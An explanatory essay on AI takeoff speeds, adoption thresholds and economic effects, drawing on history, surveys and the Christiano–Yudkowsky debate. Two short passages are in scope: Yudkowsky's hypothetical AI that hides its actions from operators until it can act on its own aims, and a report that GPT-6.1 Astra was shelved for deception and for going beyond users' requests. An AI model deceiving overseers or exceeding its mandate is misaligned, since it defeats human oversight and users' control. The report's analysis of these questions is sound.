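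Google's releases have been especially frequent. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. But a count of releases can be misleading. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google had released four of its small, cheap Flash models in 106 days while its flagship was months late. The best of the four ranked only tenth on Artificial Analysis's index. Such releases can still increase uptake, because a cheaper model may bring in people whose thresholds for adopting AI depend on price.

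Frequent releases make progress look gradual only to people who follow them. Someone who tries a chatbot once a year will see the same 14-point improvement whether it came in one step or eight, and may well describe it as a sudden leap. A company may also still switch all at once when AI reaches its threshold for adoption, although smaller steps make it easier to predict when that will happen.

### Investment after ChatGPT

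A launch can also affect capability later by attracting money. The table compares the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta with the best score on Epoch's index. The spending figures up to 2024 are approximate totals from the companies' accounts. The 2025 total comes from Tom's Hardware, and the 2026 total is the sum of the plans that Fortune listed that October: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

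| Year | Capital spending (billions) | Best public score by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $150 | – |
| 2023 | $150 | 126 |
| 2024 | $230 | 143 |
| 2025 | $410 | 155 |
| 2026 | Up to $740 | About 166 (October) |

Spending did not rise in the first full year after ChatGPT. Part of the reason is that the total includes Amazon's spending on warehouses, which it was cutting, so the other companies' spending on data centres may have risen sooner than the total suggests. Spending then grew almost fivefold in three years. It rose by more than three quarters in 2025, which is evidence that cheaper models did not reduce the demand for chips, as investors had feared they would after R1 that January.

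ChatGPT probably caused much of the increase by showing that ordinary people wanted such products. But the companies had been building data centres for AI before it launched, and later models gave them more reasons to continue.

It is less clear that the money sped up progress. The index began rising faster in 2024, when spending had barely begun to rise and data centres ordered after ChatGPT were only starting to open. Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which owed more to a new training method than to new data centres. Spending has more than tripled since 2024, but the index's growth has not sped up again.

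The extra money wasn't necessarily wasted. Each further point on the index may cost more than the last, in which case the extra spending kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. A point also doesn't represent a fixed amount of practical improvement, so 14 points in 2026 could be a larger practical gain than 14 points in 2025.

If progress does depend on rising investment, a loss of confidence could slow it. *Tug-of-War* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that investors spent much of November 2026 worrying about an AI investment bust, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3.8 percent that month. Yardeni thinks the economic facts did not justify the panic. A real bust would test how much progress depends on investment better than the boom has, because it would show whether capability keeps rising at the same rate when spending falls.

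## Do jumps in use bring jumps in economic and social effects?

Economic effects usually follow a jump in use by years or decades, because companies have to change how they work before a new technology makes them much more productive. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, fits this pattern so far. More than 60 percent of working-age Americans use it, but its effect on national productivity is still hard to detect. Harms can arrive sooner when they don't depend on companies changing how they work. AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, rose sharply in autumn 2026.

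### How long the earlier technologies took

Passenger flights, online shopping and mobile advertising were all still small years after the famous launches.

| Launch | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright at Le Mans, 1908 | About 6,000 passengers on US airlines in 1926 | Airliners overtook ships on the Atlantic in the late 1950s |
| Mosaic, 1993 | Under 1% of US retail sales were online at the end of 1999 | 16% in 2024 |
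| iPhone, 2007 | 5% of US online advertising revenue came from mobile devices in 2011 | 51% in 2016 |

The retail figures come from the US Census Bureau and the advertising figures from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association.

Each business needed things that the launch did not supply. Airlines needed airports and more reliable engines, and online shops needed secure payments, warehouses and customers who trusted them. Change could be quick once these were in place. At the start of 2012 Facebook earned almost nothing from advertising on phones, but by the end of 2013 more than half of its advertising revenue came from phones.

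Armies used aeroplanes much sooner than airlines did. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, three years after Le Mans, and Britain's air force had more than 20,000 aircraft by the end of 1918. A government at war could pay for aircraft without first persuading millions of passengers that flying was safe.

A larger online share of sales does not necessarily mean more output, since a book bought online may replace one bought in a shop. Productivity, the output from each hour of work, is a better measure of economic impact. In 1998, five years after Mosaic, the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Smith (2026) replies in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that a productivity boom was already under way, and that the internet contributed to it by helping companies manage suppliers and find customers.

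But the productivity boom began around 1995, when online shops had barely opened, so the web can't have started it. Companies had been buying computers for decades by then. Smartphones brought no similar boom, and *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites the modest productivity growth of the smartphone era as a reason not to expect too much of AI.

### Electric motors and factory buildings

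Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) gives the best-known explanation for such delays. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share reached half around 1919, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shaft, and the whole system had to run even if only one machine was in use. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts.

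The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order they were used, stop one without stopping the rest, and build cheaper single-storey factories. But an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to pull it down. David found that the growth of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

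Even when use of a technology jumps, most of the economic benefit can arrive gradually. Suppose every factory in a country switches to electric motors in the same year, which raises output by 2 percent at once. Redesigning a factory raises its output by another 30 percent, but owners redesign only when they replace a building, and they replace one in thirty each year. The country's factory output then rises by 2 percent in the first year and by about 1 percent a year for the next thirty years.

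### The argument over "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual for similar reasons. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes four steps between a technical advance and its effect on society. Developers build a capable model, companies turn it into useful products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. Each step takes time, and a better model does not remove the delays in the later steps. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved knows how serious the drawbacks are.

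They also argue that AI often speeds up work that was not causing the delay. If a project needs two weeks of drafting and eight weeks of approvals, instant drafting shortens it by only a fifth. In law, faster drafting may simply lead both sides to produce more documents.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI transforming the world within a few years, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. In its reply to their original essay, the writer Scott Alexander argued that AI was already spreading unusually fast. He pointed to heavy use by professionals, use in government, and a chart of how quickly ChatGPT had gained users compared with other products.

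Narayanan and Kapoor call a popular chart of this kind, which shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, the most misleading evidence of rapid adoption. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which grow slowly at first because they are less useful with few users, and with Spotify, which initially required an invitation, and Netflix, which required a subscription. It also counts people who tried ChatGPT out of curiosity. Meta's social network Threads grew just as fast at first, then disappointed.

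They add that ChatGPT took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. This part of the argument is weaker, because the 100 million figure was probably far too high. Growth slowed after the first weeks but stayed rapid until at least late 2025, and curiosity alone can't explain that.

One reader of Alexander's reply asked whether ChatGPT was a new technology at all, or a well-marketed release of one that had long been in development. The same reader thought the chart should show shares of the population, not numbers of people. Someone defending the chart pointed out that it covered only about twenty years, too short for population growth to matter much.

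ChatGPT's user count grew exceptionally fast. User counts are a fair measure of how many people try a product but reveal little about how much work people do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. Use of these models then rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. People had been slow to use an available capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but one change to the product removed much of the delay.

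### What surveys of workers show

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used a repeated national survey to make a better comparison with earlier technologies. They found that Americans had adopted generative AI faster than PCs or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). At work, they had adopted it about as fast as PCs. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the internet had reached 20 percent of people after two years and PCs after three. Generative AI had reached nearly 40 percent by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

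The result depends partly on the starting dates, which were 1981 for PCs, 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI. If we count instead from the first personal computers in 1974, Mosaic in 1993 and GPT-3 in 2020, PCs took about ten years to reach 20 percent and the internet took four, while generative AI reached nearly 40 percent in four. Generative AI still spread fastest, but the earlier, slower spread of computers and phones helped a lot, because most people already owned a device that could run a chatbot.

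*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in May 2026. Among workers, 45 percent used it for their jobs. But the average time these workers spent using it for work each week had stayed flat since November 2024. Time spent on it outside work had grown only slightly.

The researchers call this adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but only one occupation in six passed 70 percent, and no single task did. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), based on a separate Census Bureau survey, found that 24 percent of people who used AI at work had used it every day in the past week, and 30 percent had not used it that week.

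Companies lag behind their employees in adopting AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, estimates that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, when about 41 percent of workers were using generative AI. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a survey of firms counts a shop with three employees as much as a large bank. But they suggest that many people were using AI for their own tasks before their employers had reorganized work around it.

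Bick and colleagues also give a simple formula for what all this use adds to productivity:

increase in productivity = sum over all tasks of (w × a × g),

where w is a task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive AI makes them. If writing reports took up 10 percent of all work, 40 percent of the people doing it used AI, and AI made them 25 percent more productive, the whole economy would gain 1 percent. A jump in the number of users raises a, but the result stays small if people use AI for few tasks or gain little from it.

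The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that, in the survey, the share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The time they said it saved them rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of work hours. Work that took 6.3 hours with AI would therefore have taken roughly 8.5 hours without it, a saving of about a quarter. The same calculation gives about 28 percent for late 2024. Models improved greatly between the two dates, but users did not report saving a larger share of time on the work they did with AI.

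People's reports of how much time AI saves them may be wrong. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had slowed them down. More recent tools are much better, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

Shallow adoption may not last. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks, perhaps because they only have to learn to use it once. If that is right, workers will probably come to use AI for more of their tasks over several years.

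### GDP and productivity in 2026

Building AI has affected the American economy more visibly than using it has. Spending on data centres and their equipment began climbing well above its earlier trend in mid-2024. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending equalled 1.3 percent of GDP, the value of everything the country produces. But about three quarters of it went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses one of the Federal Reserve's economic models to estimate that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

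AI companies' rising share prices also made Americans richer, so they spent more. Furman puts the two effects together at about 0.6 percent of GDP. Both depend on what investors expect of AI and would disappear if investors lost confidence, even if people kept using AI as before. They are not evidence that AI has made workers more productive. Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

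Others think the gains have begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who points out that US productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025. Brynjolfsson describes a J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises because companies learning to use a new technology spend time and money on changes that produce nothing yet. On this view, the rise began in 2025.

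Two findings give reason to doubt that AI caused the recent productivity growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that productivity had mostly picked up before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that excludes growth from adding equipment or working people and machines harder. This measure rose by just 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5 percent. A single year of this measure is noisy, but a large productivity boom would probably have shown up in it.

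AI could easily have raised productivity slightly without a visible change in the statistics. If workers had spent all the time they said AI saved them on more work, output per hour would have grown about a third of a percentage point faster each year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons.

Companies' experiences also differ widely. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that in July 2026 Furman divided companies into three groups. Some had become temporarily less productive because they had hired people to experiment with AI. Most had not yet used it on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth had worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Furman expects national productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year as more companies learn to use AI, a large but not sudden change. The gains would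 come suddenly only if many companies reorganized at about the same time.

### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for earlier effects on jobs, because much of their work is conversation that a chatbot might handle. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that employment was 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. The company, which tracks workforces, has 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009. Employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

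The timing and the comparison with similar jobs both suggest that AI caused the decline. It began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in step with other office work until ChatGPT's launch, but has since stalled or fallen while other office work kept growing. Still, the decline has been gradual, at about 5 percent in total, or roughly 2 percent a year.

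Job growth in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, seems to contradict this. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that, by the industry's own figures, the country's contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Both sets of figures could be right if companies are moving work from expensive countries to cheaper ones while AI reduces the total. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who goes further and argues that AI is fuelling the growth of offshore call centres.

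AI can have this effect by making each worker more useful. The Straits Times describes a study in which AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour, with the largest gains for the least experienced. Employment can grow if clients respond to the lower cost by ordering much more support, but it will shrink if they order only a little more.

Philippine growth does not rule out job losses from AI, because hiring might have been faster without it. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the industry's job growth was slowing while its export revenue was still rising. The industry has also cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, counting related technology services. But the original target required almost 10 percent growth a year, so the cut may only correct an unrealistic plan.

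Effects like these may reach new workers first. The Straits Times cites a Stanford study that found weaker job growth among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI than among their peers in other occupations, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them. This correlation may have causes other than AI, but it would fit a gradual adjustment, since a company can leave vacancies unfilled long before it dismisses anyone.

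### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks changed much faster. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were not novel. The NCSC thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

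According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring, it received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. Investigators think that many of the breaches, but not all, involved AI. The number of reports may also exaggerate the number of attacks, because one attack on a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to report a breach. According to Newsweek (2026), the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled attackers had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

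The NCSC's explanation suggests that attackers had reached an adoption threshold. They were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. Since the attacks were familiar, lower cost and easier access seem more likely causes than a new technical ability. Publicity may also have contributed, if criminals copied others' successes.

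### Why harm can come before productivity

A few people can cause a large rise in cyberattacks. Suppose ten criminal groups each manage one break-in every five weeks, or two a week between them. One group then starts using AI to try far more targets and manages two break-ins a week. The total rises to 3.8 a week, an increase of 90 percent, although the other nine groups change nothing. In the formula for productivity, the increase is large because g is 900 percent, even though a is only 10 percent.

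An ordinary business can rarely multiply its output like this. It needs customers for ten times as much, and employees have to check the AI's work because a serious mistake could cost the company money or break the law. An attacker can ignore a hundred failures if the next attempt succeeds. A company selling AI services also has to persuade each client to change how it works, while an attacker doesn't need the victim's agreement.

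One person could do widespread damage on the internet long before businesses learned to profit from it. In November 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program that disabled thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected. Amazon did not open its online shop until 1995.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument helps explain why defences lag. The practices that would have stopped nearly all the attacks already existed, but organizations have to find money for them, train staff and replace old systems. Slow adoption therefore delays both AI's economic benefits and protection against its misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that slow adoption gives society time to shape many of AI's effects, but there is less time when attackers can adopt AI faster than their targets can adopt better security.

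Some harms that need only a few users do not rise quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that by 2025 AI had not been used to manipulate elections on the scale many people had predicted. A few people can produce propaganda, but it has to change the minds of many voters, who hear plenty of other messages, whereas a break-in needs only one weak system. By contrast, some harms that appeared early involved large numbers of users but no organizations, such as chatbots that reinforced vulnerable people's delusions.

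## How far do these precedents apply to future AI?

The precedents give good reason to expect AI's effects to come in sudden jumps even if its capability grows smoothly. They are a poor guide to the size or timing of those jumps, because developers can use AI to build better AI before the public sees either version, whereas nobody could use an aeroplane to invent a better one.

### From smooth capability to lumpy impact

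The argument from the precedents has four steps:

1. AI's capability grows smoothly.
2. People and organizations start using AI when it crosses their adoption thresholds, or when a launch makes them aware of it or makes it easier to use.
3. Many of them may therefore start at about the same time.
4. If their use quickly changes output, jobs or safety, impact will be lumpy.

Published models have improved fairly smoothly so far, and AI Impacts found that very large jumps in capability are rare in any technology. But an index that averages many tests hardly moves when AI suddenly gets better at one kind of work. Steady progress up to 2026 also doesn't rule out a change of pace in 2027.

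Thresholds and launches clearly affected the uptake of ChatGPT and coding agents. It is less certain that many users will start at the same time in future, because AI does thousands of different jobs. Suppose AI becomes good enough for 1,000 kinds of work, spread evenly over ten years, and everyone in each line of work adopts it as soon as it is good enough. About two kinds of work would switch each week, and total use would rise almost smoothly. Total use would jump only if many kinds of work depended on the same improvement. For example, if 600 of them need an agent that remembers last month's work, one improvement in memory could make AI good enough for all 600 at once.

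Whether impact follows quickly depends on the user. Offices have been slow to change how they work, but criminals have not.

A sudden increase in a technology's impact does not by itself show a jump in capability, since a price cut, a product launch or a new law could also cause it. Gradual growth in impact does not prove that capability grew gradually either, because slow adoption could spread the effects of a sudden advance over decades. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, therefore separates how quickly AI improves around human level from how quickly its impact grows.

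### Christiano's test

Some writers define AI takeoff as the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and others as the period in which it begins to transform the economy. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now.

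Christiano (2018), in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, expects a slow takeoff because a worse version of something is easier to build, and a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact as human-level AI itself. Weaker AI should therefore have transformed the world before the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano thinks history mostly supports this reasoning, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

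The test measures speed, not smoothness, as three invented economies show.

| | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in year 1 | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Growth in year 2 | 3% | 20% | 10% |
| Growth in year 3 | 3% | 20% | 20% |
| Growth in year 4 | 3% | 20% | 40% |
| Growth in year 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Output after four years, starting from 100 | 113 | 207 | 194 |
| Takeoff | Fast | Slow | Fast |

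Economy B has a slow takeoff even though its growth jumps from 20 to 100 percent. Economy C's growth rises steadily, but it has a fast takeoff because its output hasn't quite doubled before the final year begins.

The test's result also depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. Suppose world output doubled during 2029. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must also have doubled between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028, which would take growth of about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. So anyone who expects AI to transform the economy before 2030 almost has to predict a fast takeoff by this test, even if they expect AI to improve smoothly.

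### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, discussed takeoff speeds with Christiano in 2021. He accepted that any powerful AI will have forerunners, but denied that a forerunner with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that a better forerunner can be useless if other obstacles remain. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour saves little time when approval takes months. He expects world output to stay near its usual trend until some AI can get around such obstacles, and he expects disaster then.

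A small improvement in an AI's abilities can also change its incentives suddenly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with aims of its own that can hide 95 percent of what it does. It would do nothing suspicious, because its operators might catch it. A slightly better AI that could hide everything might act on its aims at once, and its operators would have seen no smaller version of the event beforehand.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less than a tenth of our impact. Christiano thinks this is a weak comparison because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for scientific ability, while developers will try to make every version of AI useful. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that a small change to a brain can make it capable in many fields at once. Christiano's point seems stronger for AI that companies sell, since customers reward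 usefulness at every stage, but it doesn't rule out a design that suddenly works in many more fields than its makers intended.

Yudkowsky also points out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were unpowered gliders and kites, not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower than their first successful one. But that 1903 aeroplane was itself a poor early version. It stayed up for less than a minute, and the brothers needed almost two more years to make it practical.

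The Wright brothers' 1905 machine is a better example for Yudkowsky. It could do most of what Wilbur later showed at Le Mans, yet it had almost no impact for three years because the brothers had hidden it and few people believed them, not because it fell short of some technical threshold. So a forerunner can have little impact even when it is very good.

### A bet on mathematics, and later revisions

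Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a near-term prediction they disagreed about. They chose whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave this less than an 8 percent chance of happening by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal result. Yudkowsky had thought it about twice as likely as Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much. If AI had failed, the shift towards Christiano would have been only 92/84, or about 10 percent. Christiano at first recommended updating in this way, then withdrew the advice because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. (Commenters disagreed about whether the result met the exact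 terms.)

However, the medal is weak evidence of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that a Google system had solved a medium-hard problem from a similar American contest that May, and concludes that the capability was not new. Christiano evidently underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but that improvement could still have been smooth.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky held an extreme version of his position. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He later proposed judging the dispute by how much AI earns before it transforms the economy, and guessed that general-purpose AI would bring in about $1 billion in 2023. By February 2026, Claude Code alone had annualized revenue of more than twice that amount. This supports Christiano a little,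 but Yudkowsky had never put a limit on what early AI could earn.

Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the speed of AI progress. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that AI progress looks incremental from some points of view. It still predicts that AI will cross critical thresholds, but says the book's argument requires only that AI eventually surpass people.

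The website compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in the uranium makes an enormous difference. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads to 0.99 new ones, the reaction dies out, but if each leads to 1.01, one neutron becomes about 21,000 after a thousand rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows where AI's thresholds are or how near they may be, so we can't use the comparison to predict when a jump will come. A critical article in Lawfare treats what will happen before the first superhuman AI as a question their book doesn't settle.

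The evidence up to December 2026 is mixed. AI can solve famous problems in mathematics but has hardly affected productivity, as Yudkowsky would expect. But investors have invested heavily in it, and customers already pay a great deal for imperfect versions, which fits Christiano's view better.

### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

New smartphones spread only as fast as people replaced their phones, but AI reaches most people through devices they already own. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and a single update could give all of them a better model on the same day. Use of a new capability could therefore jump more sharply than in any of the precedents, even if the number of users doesn't change.

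Developers can also use a model without launching it. OpenAI had GPT-4 seven months before the public did. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result, it said it did not plan to release a model that good "for many months", in a statement reproduced by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale. The Wrights had such a prototype in 1905, but while they kept it secret they could only fly it around a field, whereas an unreleased AI can write code and run experiments for its developer.

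This means AI may speed up its own development. Each improvement makes research faster, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Whether progress becomes an explosion depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of capability takes 12 months. If each doubling then takes 20 percent less time than the last, because research speeds up faster than the difficulty grows, ten doublings take four and a half years. If each takes 10 percent longer instead, ten doublings take 16 years. A modest change in the balance between the two effects can therefore turn slowing progress into accelerating progress, even though no single improvement is larger than the others.

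METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI was doing AI research. This is evidence that the first effect is already large. But it could be a one-time doubling or part of a continuing acceleration, and it may take several more generations of models to tell which.

Some work also gains little until AI can do nearly every step. Suppose a project has many equally long steps that people must do in order, and AI does any step it can handle 100 times as fast as a person.

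| Share of steps AI can do | How many times faster the project finishes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 17 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

If a project consists of equally long steps and AI does each one 100 times as fast as a person, automating the first half of the steps roughly doubles the project's speed, and so does automating the last hundredth. If AI were 1,000 times as fast as a person, automating the last hundredth would make the project about 11 times faster. Steady automation could therefore have most of its impact near the end, which favours Yudkowsky's view. But even with AI 100 times as fast, the project would run about five times as fast once 80% of the steps were automated, and about nine times as fast at 90%. Those gains would be extremely valuable, so weaker AI would still matter, as long as people could use it to speed up whole projects and not just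 isolated parts of them.

### Models held back or withdrawn

The people who decide when to release a model can also create jumps. In June 2026 the US government interrupted access to two Anthropic models that were already in use. Anthropic had first offered Claude Mythos to selected users, then released Claude Fable for general use, with the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

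On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable or Mythos, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The government feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Both models became available again to all their previous users on 1 July.

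Only access changed during those 19 days, not capability. Recent record-setting models had beaten the previous record on Epoch AI's index by at most about 3 points, or less than three months of progress. Fable's users therefore probably lost a few months' progress overnight and regained it overnight. A longer suspension would have led to a larger jump when access returned, but only if rivals had also held back their models. Otherwise, many users would have switched to another company's model.

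Governments can also limit a launch from the start. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, shortly before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It would also go beyond what its users had asked without checking with them. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

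Skipping a release makes the next one a bigger step for the public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, so this gap was short. If every leading company went six months without a release, the next release would raise the index by 7 points at once, assuming its usual pace of 14 points a year.

The Wrights kept their aeroplane hidden for commercial reasons and flew it again once they had contracts. The timing of future AI launches may also depend as much on safety tests and export rules as on technical progress. A jump in uptake after a delayed launch would then be evidence of the delay rather than of a breakthrough.

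### Mathematical results without a launch

In late 2026 AI had a sudden impact on mathematics, partly through models that only their developers could use. On 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers and compute the Fourier transform (a basic tool of signal processing) in slightly fewer steps than the best earlier methods (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

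Internal models produced two more results in early December. Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Two days later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the model constructed shapes that can be matched to an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

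These results needed no product launch because a mathematician can use a proof without using the model that found it. People also didn't have to trust the companies' claims, because computer programs checked the formal proofs of both December results. The Wrights had only eyewitnesses to support their claims until Wilbur flew at Le Mans.

A burst of proofs can occur without a jump in capability. Even a nearly complete proof is of little use to anyone waiting for the theorem, so each problem has a sharp threshold. Suppose a model's ability rises by 5 points a year, and 20 famous problems need abilities between 100 and 105. The model solves none of them for years, then solves all 20 in one year. The companies also chose which problems to attempt, how much computing power to use and when to publish, so a wave of announcements may partly reflect increased effort.

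The wider economic effects will probably come more slowly, as they usually do. Engineers still have to find out whether the new algorithms save time on real computers, then build them into software. People may not find a use for the theorems for decades, if ever.

### How much warning would there be?

If Christiano is right, the public should get years of warning, because ordinary statistics would show output growing at unprecedented rates before the most powerful systems arrived. If Yudkowsky is right, those statistics might look normal until it was too late. According to *MIRI conversations: technology forecasting and gradualism*, the risks may never look more obvious than they do now if takeoff is fast, so researchers should concentrate on the hard technical problems immediately. If takeoff is slow, the world will look very different by the time powerful AI arrives, so it makes more sense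 to build institutions that can respond.

Tom Davidson's forecasts lie between these views. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, to AI that could do all of it. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson 2023) gives these probabilities, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100.

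| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive work in the economy | AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson expects automation to start in AI research, so the transition looks slower there. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, he expects it to be already doing more than a fifth of AI research and speeding up its own progress. Watching AI research would therefore give an earlier warning than watching the economy.

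Even smooth progress could leave little time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still a bad place to ski. Of the two forecasters quoted in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) about one year after coding is fully automated, and the other expects it after about two years.

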